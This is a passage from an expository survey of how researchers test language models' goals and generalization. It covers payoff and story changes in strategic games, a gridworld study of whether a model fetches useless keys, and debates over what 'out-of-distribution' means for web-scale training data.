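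They measured how often models reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone, and how often models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, but the total payoff is highest when both cooperate.

Adding numbers to the story raised the equilibrium score in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by an average of 7.7 percentage points and lowered the total-payoff score by 10.6 points. Removing the story had a larger effect. Models cooperated in 47 percent of Prisoner's Dilemmas when given only the story, but defected, which is the equilibrium choice, in 91 percent when given only the payoffs.

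The models varied widely around these averages. With the story alone, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 percent of Prisoner's Dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent. Adding the numbers cut the total-payoff score of the GPT-5 models and a few others by 15 to 30 points. It hardly affected the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and it raised that of Grok 4.1 Fast.

The change can be surface or structural novelty, depending on the model's goal. The order of the payoffs is the same in all three versions, so a model with a stable goal that concerns only the payoffs should not respond to the change. But the payoffs are only those of the two players, and a story about autonomous weapons also involves people who might be killed. A system that wanted to prevent deaths would have a reason to cooperate in the story that it would not have in a bare table of payoffs, so removing the story is a structural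 change for that goal.

This defense is weaker for the version that keeps the story and adds numbers, because the weapons are as dangerous as before. Perhaps some models had misjudged the payoffs from the story alone, and got them right once they had the numbers. Otherwise, the numbers must have changed how the models approached the problem, for example by making it look like a game theory exercise.

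Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve outcomes by letting the players exchange messages or sign contracts. In Chicken, this made outcomes worse. Each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome is a crash, which happens if neither swerves. After learning that the other player would swerve, models often went straight. Mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and to 38 percent with contracts. Still, going straight is the best reply to a player who swerves, so these choices are some evidence that the models were using the payoffs.

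### Changing which action pays

When a tester changes payoffs, the new numbers may affect a model's behavior even if they don't change the game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tests this by multiplying every payoff by a constant, which gives the same game in different units. The models' behavior still shifted, and the shifts varied by model and language.

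*Exploit or conform?* (2026) includes both this control and a change of incentives. In one condition, cooperating had a benefit of $3 and a cost of $1.50, and three models cooperated 91 to 96 percent of the time. The control multiplied both amounts by 1,000, which raised each model's rate by about one percentage point. Raising only the cost, to $4.50, reduced cooperation to 7 percent or less. The control worked less well in another condition, where the same multiplication raised one model's cooperation from 36 to 69 percent. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found a milder response to incentives. It made the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma harsher or gentler, and all the models it tested became more selfish or more cooperative accordingly.

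A response to incentives can still differ from what game theory prescribes. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, picks Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, picks Left or Right. These are their prizes, as multiples of a base amount, with Row's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

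Raising k makes Top more attractive to Row, but in equilibrium Row's behavior shouldn't change. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 2 − p on average from Left and 1 + p from Right. These are equal when p = 1/2, whatever k is. If Row plays Top more often than that, Column can profit by always playing Right.

With k at 8 and reasoning turned on, the models playing Row chose Top 95 to 99.7 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment, 96 percent of people also chose Top. The models' choices count against the claim that they both pursue money and expect their opponents to reason well. They may still have been trying to earn money, because a Row player who expects Left half the time earns 4.5 on average from Top and 1.5 from Bottom. That makes Top the obvious choice for anyone who doesn't consider how Column will respond.

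When k is 2, neither action has an advantage against an even mix, and the models nearly always followed a surface detail, choosing whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as Row.

Option order can also affect choices when the payoffs favor one action. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that swapping the order of the two actions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. So a tester who changes the payoffs also has to shuffle the options, or an effect of option order could be mistaken for an effect of the incentives.

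The same study has the most direct test of whether models follow the payoffs of a famous game or the results usually reported for it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other either accepts the split or refuses it, which leaves both with nothing. Accepting any offer is better than getting nothing, but people tend to refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed one payoff so that the player who refused got 40 points.

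A player who wants points should now refuse any offer below 40. A model that only imitates people would also refuse 20 and accept 45, and would choose differently from that player only for offers between roughly 30 and 40. Models rarely made offers in that range themselves, so Bin Tareaf gave every model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50, including 33 and 37.

Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill switched from refusing to accepting at the right place, and it was the only one that had been through reasoning training. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30, which is where people usually set their threshold, and lost 7 and 3 points by accepting 33 and 37. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. Two other models refused nearly every offer in the ordinary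 game, where refusing never gains points. A tester who only counted refusals in the new game could have mistaken them for models that followed the incentives.

Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds of every run but defected in the final round in 32 percent of runs. In the ordinary game, players often defect in the last round because the opponent cannot retaliate afterward. With the new payoffs, defecting only loses points, so the model was probably reproducing the familiar pattern from the ordinary game.

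These were small open models, and eleven of the twelve had no reasoning training. Current leading models probably do much better. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models play 27 games for which researchers had computed an exact equilibrium strategy. The frontier models broke even against that strategy, so almost every move they made was a best reply to it.

### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the incentives the same and changes the causal relations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, grids drawn in text, with symbols for the walls, the agent's position and a goal square. The prompt told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one step at a time, and the researchers compared each choice with the shortest routes,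 which they computed separately.

They tested two kinds of change. First they rotated, reflected or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. Then they added a key, with or without a locked door. Two goals that someone might attribute to the agent predict different results for some of these changes:

| Grid | "It seeks the goal square" | "It collects keys" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
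| Rotated or reflected, no key | Performance unchanged | No prediction | No significant difference |
| Key, and a locked door in the way | Takes the key, then goes to the goal | Takes the key | Took the key in 100% of runs and always reached the goal |
| Key, no door | Ignores the key unless it is on the way | Takes the key | Took the key in 17% of runs and reached the goal in 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | Either route | Route with the key | Took the key in 67.3% of runs |

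Rotating a grid tests whether an agent relies on a crude habit, such as usually moving up and to the right. An agent with that habit might do well when the goal was in that direction, but would do badly once the grid was rotated. Rotation is surface novelty, because the individual moves change but the same way of finding a route still works. Arghal and colleagues compared 300 pairs of grids for each transformation and found no significant difference in how often the agent reached the goal or in how many of its moves were optimal. This result supports "it finds routes to the goal" over "it favors certain directions", but doesn't show how the agent treats keys.

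The locked door tests whether the agent can do something that is useful only as a means to something else. An agent that always stepped towards the goal would get stuck at the door. GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. However, the prompt explained that a locked door opens only for an agent with the key, and that the agent must fetch the key first if a door blocks its path, so the model didn't have to work out this plan itself. The result is evidence that the agent doesn't value only keys, because it would then have no reason to continue to the goal square, but it could still value both keys and reaching the goal.

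Removing the door is the most informative change. The key looks the same, but picking it up no longer affects whether the agent can reach the goal. The agent left the key alone in 83 percent of runs, which is strong evidence against "it collects keys" as a general description. However, 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, which is mild evidence against "it seeks the goal square and nothing else".

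The 75 percent applies only to the roughly 3 percent of the agent's moves that weren't optimal, so only about 2 in every 100 moves were detours towards the key. It is also hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid, a random step brings an agent closer to any given square perhaps half the time, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how often non-optimal moves would go towards the key by chance.

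Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the task in the prompt. A simpler possibility is that the prompt itself may have led the model to assume the key was useful. The researchers used the same prompt for all the grids with keys, so it included a long explanation of how keys open doors even when the grid had no door. Its worked example also contained a key and a door.

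The grid with two equally short routes tests something different. An agent that seeks only the goal square can take either route, so a preference for the one with the key is compatible with seeking the goal. Similarly, Foster's models could be seeking money and still pick the first option when both options paid the same.

The 67.3 percent figure also lacks a baseline. It shows an effect of the key only if the agent would otherwise have taken that route about half the time. Arghal and colleagues ran a matching grid without a key, which could have settled this, but they don't report how often the agent took the same route there. They report that the squares visited with and without the key overlapped by about 66 percent, but two runs on an identical grid would also differ somewhat because the model's choices are partly random. This grid was also hard for the agent, which failed to reach the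 goal in about a quarter of runs even without a key.

Together, the results fit an agent that mostly seeks the goal square and has a weak attraction to keys. One could test this by treating a key as worth a certain number of extra steps. If that number is about two, the agent should often take a key that adds one step to its route and rarely take one that adds six. A key collector would take both. Errors caused by confusion about the map wouldn't follow this pattern.

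Confusion is a serious possibility, because the agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. In full mazes, only two thirds of its moves were optimal. To find out whether it was misreading the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On ordinary grids, an average of 58 percent of the non-optimal moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed grid, so many errors could come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a competing goal. But the reconstruction is rough. The agent's moves were optimal more often on the real grid (87 percent) than on the reconstructed one (82.5 percent), which is odd if the agent was acting on the reconstruction. This analysis used grids without keys, so it doesn't explain the detours.

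In an early trial, the researchers hid most of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model of the time, both retraced their steps and walked towards known dead ends. The researchers set this version aside because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of interest in the goal. Hiding the grid greatly changes the agent's task, but failing at it provides almost no evidence about the agent's goals.

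### Famous games and ordinary keys

All four games that Lorè and Heydari used have names and have been written about before. Like reversed tic-tac-toe, they may already be in the training corpus even if earlier tests didn't use them. The prompts even labeled the actions "C" and "D", the usual textbook abbreviations.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) left out the game's name and the story about prisoners so that models wouldn't recognize the game. This is only a partial remedy, because a model could still recognize the game from its pattern of payoffs.

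*CHBench* (2025) argues that pretraining causes no leakage in such games, because a classic game is a whole class of games and not one specific instance. This argument is weak for the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is the best reply in every instance, so a model that has learned the answer for the class doesn't need to look at the payoffs. One worked example could be a semantic duplicate of all the others under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition. The argument is stronger for games such as Snowdrift, where the right mix of actions depends on the exact payoffs.

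Knowing a famous game doesn't determine how a model will play it. When GPT-4 explained a choice in Stag Hunt, it called the game a classic Prisoner's Dilemma but chose to cooperate. The standard answer for a Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, so GPT-4 wasn't simply recalling it. Bin Tareaf asked the twelve models whether they recognized the experiments, and their answers didn't predict how they behaved. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from OpenAI and Google played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma very differently, although both had presumably trained on the same literature. OpenAI's model tended to cooperate, while Google's gave more weight to how long the match was likely to last.

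Randomly generated payoffs are a stronger remedy. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on random payoff tables with no names or story, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model had a perfect score on textbook games. For each random table, it had to give the probability with which each player should choose each action, and it succeeded if at least one of four attempts came close to an equilibrium. It succeeded on 34 percent of tables with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five.

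Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had been recalling the textbook answers. That is probably part of the explanation, since choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff succeeded on 72 percent of the two-action tables. But the random games are also harder, because many require a player to mix actions in exact proportions, which the Prisoner's Dilemma never does. The model could also learn the missing skill. After finetuning on solved random tables with two or three actions, it succeeded on 61 percent of tables with five actions.

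Another option is to invent games. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) used 121 grid games, most of which nobody had publicly proposed before. Many were variants of tic-tac-toe. The models' task was to judge how fair and fun the games were, not to play them, but the same games could also be used to test play.

Keys and doors are at least as familiar as the Prisoner's Dilemma, since they appear in many video games and puzzles. This familiarity makes the result from the locked-door grid hard to interpret, because a model could fetch the key out of habit or to reach the goal. It makes the grid without a door a more useful test, because a model acting out of habit would still fetch the key, while one pursuing the goal would ignore it. Offers of 33 and 37 points in Bin Tareaf's version of the ultimatum game also separate habit from pursuit of the goal. A familiar setting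 can therefore still provide good evidence about a goal if the change makes the familiar response a mistake.

A tester could check whether habit caused the detours by borrowing the idea behind the wug test and replacing the key with an invented object, such as a "florp" that opens a "dask". If the agent ignores a useless florp but still detours for a useless key, associations from training are the likely cause. If it detours for both, the explanation in the prompt is the more likely cause, and the tester could check this by running a third version without the explanation.

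## Whether out-of-distribution has a definite meaning for web-scale training data

A model's training data may include a famous game or a key-and-door puzzle, so testers look for situations that are not in the data, which they usually call out-of-distribution (OOD). The term has an exact definition in statistics, but applying it requires a description of the process that produced the training data, and nobody can describe that process for a large part of the web.

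### The textbook definition

Let P be the probability distribution behind the training examples and Q the distribution behind the test examples, where an example is an input x together with its correct output y. The test is out-of-distribution if Q differs from P. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| for any set of examples A.

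It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Keysers and colleagues could apply this definition directly because a program generated their questions about films from 443 known rules. No such program generates a web corpus, so a researcher has to estimate P from the corpus alone.

The simplest definition treats the training corpus as the whole distribution, so any text outside it has probability zero. Almost every new prompt is then out-of-distribution. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a public training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for pieces of Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was collected. The Pile lacked 98 percent of the ten-token pieces and practically all of the 100-token ones. Even a simple request for a recipe is usually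 longer than ten tokens.

The alternative is to smooth the distribution by giving some probability to texts that aren't in the corpus. A language model does this by assigning every possible next token a probability above zero. But then every string has some probability, and nothing lies outside the distribution.

A probability threshold can't reliably identify out-of-distribution texts, because a probable text need not be typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. The most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of about 0.00003. Any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, yet the coin normally produces sequences of roughly that kind and almost never produces 100 heads. A threshold low enough to count the ordinary sequences as in-distribution also counts 100 heads as in-distribution. Longer texts also have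 lower probabilities, whatever they are about.

The definition fails in another way when applied to a whole test set. Suppose that 0.1 percent of a corpus is mathematics, and a tester draws questions at random from that part. Mathematics has probability 0.001 under P and 1 under Q, so the total variation distance is 0.999, out of a maximum of 1. The test counts as extremely far out-of-distribution, although every question in it is in the corpus. Q differs from P for nearly any benchmark, and that difference doesn't establish that anything in the benchmark is new.

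### Several training distributions, most of them secret

A modern language model also has more than one training distribution P. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call the single-distribution definition too coarse and use a separate distribution for each stage of training: pretraining, finetuning on instructions and answers, and later training on people's preferences. An input is out-of-distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution "in some specified sense". For example, a coding request in an odd format could be ordinary for pretraining but unusual for finetuning. If the model fails on this request, it probably has the knowledge but doesn't follow the instruction.

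This definition is an improvement, but the phrase "in some specified sense" does not solve the threshold problem. The definition also counts an input as out-of-distribution for the whole model if it is out-of-distribution for any stage that matters to the task, and the tester has to decide which stages matter.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish training distributions by how much of them outsiders can observe. Outsiders may have a few summary statistics about a proprietary model's pretraining data, or nothing. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, tries to address this by measuring how much its images overlap with the training data of open models. It estimates with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of open models have at most 5 percent overlap, and uses this as evidence about closed models. This inference is shaky because a company that keeps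 its data secret may well have data that the open projects lack.

The test distribution Q can also be unclear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, argues that for language models the scoring rule is part of the test distribution, so changing the scoring rule makes a different test even if the questions stay the same. It also notes that when a model acts over many steps, the data it receives depend on its own behavior. An agent that detours for a useless key reaches positions that a more direct agent never reaches, and nobody can write down the distribution of those positions before the agent has moved.

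### Four substitutes

Since nobody can write down P, researchers have proposed measures that they can compute from the training data, or at least from its date.

One is the convex hull. If the training examples are points on a sheet of paper, their hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, the hull of the points x₁, …, x_N contains every weighted average

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_Nx_N,

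where the weights λ are at least 0 and add up to 1. On this definition a new point inside the hull is interpolation and a point outside it is extrapolation. No threshold is needed, which is attractive.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that with more than about 100 dimensions, nearly every new point falls outside the convex hull of the training data. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero as d grows, unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. That threshold is roughly 11 trillion points for d = 100 and about 2 × 10⁷⁴ for d = 512.

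Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes for each picture in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and kept a random subset of those numbers. For the same pictures, the share of test pictures inside the hull of the training pictures fell from 90 percent with 10 numbers per picture to 26 percent with 20 and 1 percent with 30. Since image networks do well on test pictures outside the hull, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull does not indicate how well a model generalizes.

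Another of their examples shows a problem with using the hull to classify combinations. If every coordinate is 0 or 1, no point lies in the hull of the others. So if someone describes texts by yes-or-no properties (is it a question, does it mention a hedgehog), every new combination counts as extrapolation, even one that differs from each of a thousand training texts in only one property.

Counting absent word sequences, or n-grams, is a problematic measure of novelty because the result depends heavily on sequence length. A large corpus contains nearly all pairs of words but lacks nearly all long sequences. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that sequences of more than six words in model-written text were almost always new.

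A model can also learn a text that is absent from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the passages. Some of these passages had near-copies left in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. A stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, cut the figure to about 1 percent. But the researchers could deliberately get around any reasonable choice of n, the number of consecutive tokens that counts as a match, for example by finetuning a model on many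 pieces of a text that were each too short to match.

The third substitute is the distance to the nearest training document. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of a text y as

the smallest value of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) over all documents d in the corpus,

where φ turns a text into an embedding. They applied it to text written by SmolLM, a family of small models with public training data, but the formula would work for test questions too. It copes with rewording and treats novelty as a continuous scale.

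Raw similarity scores aren't comparable, because they depend on the text's length, its subject and the search system. Davydov and colleagues therefore divide each score by the median score for new human writing of the same length and kind. A result of 1 means the text is about as close to the corpus as new human writing is. They also have to exclude wrong answers on their subject-specific tests, because nonsense resembles nothing in the corpus and so counts as highly novel.

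For testing goals, a worse fault is that embeddings track a text's topic. "Three in a row wins" and "three in a row loses" would probably have very similar embeddings, though they call for different moves. A description of the sum-to-15 game would be further from both, although that game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe.

The last of the four criteria is whether the test was written after data collection ended. If a developer stopped collecting data in January, an exam written the following June can't be in the corpus. This is the only criterion of the four that an outsider can apply to a secret corpus, provided that the stated cutoff date is right and covers the later training stages. It can work better than holding out a random sample, which may overlap with the training set. Merrill and colleagues found that 25 percent of the Pile's own held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with its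 training set, and 2.4 percent appeared there in full.

However, a recent date only guarantees that the text is new, and the problem may be old. Merrill and colleagues regard the later Reddit posts and papers in their study as in-distribution for the Pile, because the Pile has plenty of text of both kinds. The June exam may include a question about how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11, and semantic duplicates of such questions are easy to find in training data, as the search of Olmo 3's data showed. A question about an event in June is new, but it mostly tests whether the model has the information, and a model without a search tool can only guess.

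### Saying where the shift is

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on generalization in language processing, containing 619 experiments, and built a scheme for describing what each experiment tests. One part of it is the "locus" of the shift, meaning the stages between which the data change. The shift can lie

- between training and testing, for a model with one stage of training;
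- between finetuning and testing;
- between pretraining and finetuning;
- between pretraining and testing, with no relevant change in between;
- in several of these places at once.

In the COGS experiments with T5, "hedgehog" appeared as an object in the test data but not in the finetuning data, though it almost certainly appeared as one in the pretraining data. Whether such a sentence was out-of-distribution for T5 therefore can't be answered without specifying the training stage.

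The scheme of Hupkes and colleagues also requires a property, written τ, that varies across the data. They start from a base distribution that covers all the data in the experiment. One filter on τ selects the training distribution from it, and another selects the test distribution. If τ is sentence length, a researcher could train on sentences of up to 20 words and test on longer ones.

Many researchers specify neither the property nor the stage. Hupkes and colleagues call these cases "assumed shifts". The researchers say they are testing generalization, but they don't check how the test data relate to the training data. The share of such experiments grew in the years before the review, mostly in tests of pretrained models with no further training. Hupkes and colleagues think the likely cause is the use of huge corpora that are often not public.

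Their scheme also sorts shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same, while in a label shift, the same inputs have new right answers. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Adding the product type to the input turns this label shift into a covariate shift, because each complete input then has one right answer.

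The same thing happens with reversed tic-tac-toe. If the prompt doesn't mention the reversal, the same board has a new right move that no player could know. Once the prompt states the rule, every complete prompt has a fixed right move and only the inputs have changed, so this is a covariate shift. But ordinary tic-tac-toe with its rules in Finnish is also a covariate shift. A tester can therefore locate and classify a shift correctly and still not know whether the novelty is surface or structural.

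### Two experiments with CLIP

A pair of older experiments on images shows most clearly how much the choice of property matters. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learns to match images with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the caption that fits best. It did surprisingly well on test sets of sketches and paintings of everyday objects. Researchers had designed those test sets to be out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP's training data came from the web, which contains many drawings.

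Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether close matches in the training data explained how well CLIP generalizes. They measured similarity by the cosine between image embeddings. CLIP's accuracy on sketches rose with similarity, from 35 percent when the nearest training image was quite different to as much as 69 percent when the training data contained a duplicate.

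They then took a training set of about 201 million images and, for each test sketch, deleted every image that was closer to it than the closest ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4 percent. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.21 to 44.78 percent. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to score about 14 percent, so close matches explained little of CLIP's advantage.

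But a filter that deletes sketches of dogs resembling the test sketches leaves many other sketches, of cats and chairs for example. A year later, several members of the same team returned to the question. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed drawings and paintings as a category. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers on most of them, and used these to pick out 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They then trained CLIP on those images and on other sets of the same size. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over several test sets, after the researchers had removed misplaced images from the tests:

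| 57 million training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on drawings, paintings and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million photographs replaced with drawings and similar | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Random sample of the web images | 36.99 | 39.58 |

On the original, uncleaned tests, the photograph-only model scored 21.98 percent on drawings, compared with 40.66 percent for the model trained on the random sample. Removing drawings from the training data roughly halved CLIP's score on drawings without lowering its score on photographs. The classifiers used to select the photographs had a target precision of 98 percent, so up to about a million of the 57 million images may not have been clean photographs. The true score without any drawings could therefore be somewhat lower.

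When the researchers ran their classifiers on the 2023 training set with close matches to all six of its test sets removed, they found that at least 6.4 percent of it, more than 11 million images, still consisted of drawings and similar images. The two results are therefore compatible. The 2023 model had trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, and may have combined the two to classify a sketch of a dog, a possibility that Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised at the time. The sketch would then be an example of compositional novelty. The 2024 model had no sketches in its training data to combine with photographs.

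Both teams had to decide what counts as similar, and their conclusions about CLIP depended on that decision. In 2023 the researchers said they couldn't measure true out-of-distribution performance because they didn't know where the category of sketches ended, such as whether it included tattoos or a small sketch on an object in a photograph. In 2024 they used texture to draw the boundary. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, images with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions, and mixed cases went into a third group that they left out.

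### Meaningless, graded or definite

The 2024 CLIP experiment is good evidence against the view that "out-of-distribution" has lost its meaning because a web corpus contains nearly everything. Removing drawings from the training set halved accuracy on drawings without affecting accuracy on photographs, which shouldn't have happened if there were no fact about whether drawings were in the training distribution. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. These sets are much smaller than the largest ones today, but the loss showed no sign of shrinking as the training set grew. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) makes the weaker claim that web-scale training has made the boundary "blurry".

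Outsiders usually do not know what is in the training corpus. There is a definite answer to whether a closed model was trained on reversed tic-tac-toe, and it is in the developer's files.

A more popular view is that being out-of-distribution is a matter of degree. The rise in CLIP's accuracy from 35 to 69 percent fits this view well. At first sight, the results in *At the Edge of Understanding* do too. In that paper, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put typos into MMLU questions and treated the share of misspelled words as the amount of shift. With typos in 5 percent of words, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1 to 74.9 percent for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3 to 86.5 percent for the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano.

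Measuring degrees of novelty requires a scale, and the available scales don't work very well. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when the share of typos reached 5 percent and only 6 more when it rose to 75 percent. Misspelled questions are also probably not far from these models' training data, since misspellings are common on the web, and a typo can lower accuracy by removing information that the question needs. Similarity to training images predicted which sketches CLIP would get right, but deleting the most similar images reduced accuracy much less than it would have if similarity alone explained performance. Two scales can also disagree completely, as they do for reversed tic-tac-toe when one measures word overlap and the other compares the correct moves. Calling one test "further out-of-distribution" than another is therefore meaningful only if one specifies in what respect.

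That leads to the third position, that the term is definite once someone names a property and a training stage. For a property v and a stage k, look at how often each value of v occurs in the data for stage k. A test item is out-of-distribution in v for stage k if its value never occurs there, or occurs less often than some stated limit. The verdicts then differ from row to row, as they should:

| Property | Training stage | Out-of-distribution? |
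|---|---|---|
| "Hedgehog" as an object | T5's finetuning on COGS | Yes |
| "Hedgehog" as an object | T5's pretraining | Almost certainly not |
| The string "bahufowu" | T5's pretraining | Yes, the researchers searched for it |
| Drawing or photograph | CLIP's training on photographs only | Yes for drawings, apart from classifier errors |
| Drawing or photograph | CLIP's training in the 2023 experiment | No |

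This avoids the problems above, but it has costs.

 

Someone has to sort the whole corpus by the chosen property, and even separating photographs from drawings took thousands of hand-labelled images. The property may also be irrelevant to the model. A prompt whose length in characters never occurs in the training data is out-of-distribution in that respect, but nobody would expect that to matter. This is still the most defensible of the three positions, but it makes choosing the property the main difficulty, and only an experiment can show whether a property affects the model's behaviour.

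### Training from scratch on controlled data

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown training data by creating all the data themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their data consist of short strings of letters, and there are two main operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A problem requires two operations in a row, and the training data include the result of each step.

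The models got both the reasoning steps and the answer exactly right 100 percent of the time on combinations of operations from the training data, but 0.01 percent of the time on a new combination of the same two operations. In one case, a model trained on three of the four possible combinations was tested on the fourth, which required doing the second operation twice. It wrote the reasoning steps correctly every time but almost always gave the wrong answer.

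The reverse also happened when a model trained only on the first operation followed by the second had to do them in the opposite order. Its steps were always wrong, but its answers were always right because the order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were reproducing the closest pattern from training. That conclusion is convincing for these models, and nobody could have shown it as clearly with a web corpus.

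They also offer a theorem. If the loss, a measure of error, is always between 0 and B, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × TV(P, Q) + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

The bound supports their view less than it might seem to. The loss can't exceed B anyway, so the bound adds no information once the distance reaches 1/2, and the mathematics test described above has a distance of 0.999. It is also only an upper limit on the loss, so a large distance doesn't imply that a model will do badly, and the evidence for failure comes only from the experiments.

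The blogger Sean Goedecke objects in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that one can't draw broad conclusions about reasoning models from a model with about 600,000 parameters. He argues that such a model may be able to learn sequences of operations but not break them into parts. He also thinks the task is computation, not reasoning, because it never requires the model to drop one approach and try another, as large reasoning models often do. He adds that people reason badly outside their own fields too, so a fair test would include people.

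The current version of the paper partly addresses the point about size. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and finetuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and the trends are similar. But training a larger network only on letter strings does not make its training more varied. Pretraining on many kinds of text may be what teaches a model to combine parts. Orhan's finding that pretraining on code helped with English sentences is some evidence for this.

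The finetuned models did have broad pretraining, but Zhao and colleagues controlled the shift between finetuning and testing, and they acknowledge that they can't measure the distance from the pretraining data. Narrow finetuning can itself make a model less flexible. In OMEGA, training on a standard method lowered accuracy on matrix problems that needed a different one. Large models have since proved open conjectures, which would be hard to explain if broad training left them as brittle as the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

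One of the paper's smaller results, which may matter more for web-scale data, is that a model quickly picked up a missing combination when it made up about 0.015 percent of the finetuning data. Nobody has shown that this holds for pretraining, but if something similar does, a test of a property only tests something new when that property is almost completely absent from the corpus. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.015 percent is 1.5 billion tokens.

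Suresh and colleagues also used a controlled corpus, because they found it hard to define a truly out-of-distribution dataset for a heavily pretrained model. They trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, and then gave it stories with typos. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 percent more of the internal features they tracked became active. Typos were out-of-distribution for this model, but calling them out-of-distribution for Llama, which trained on ordinary web text, is an assumption.

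A compromise is to start from a real corpus, remove one kind of content and retrain, as the 2024 CLIP team did with drawings and Liu and colleagues did with memorized passages. This keeps the variety of the web while giving the researcher control over one property. Each property needs its own training run, which is expensive, and for the largest models only the developer could attempt it.

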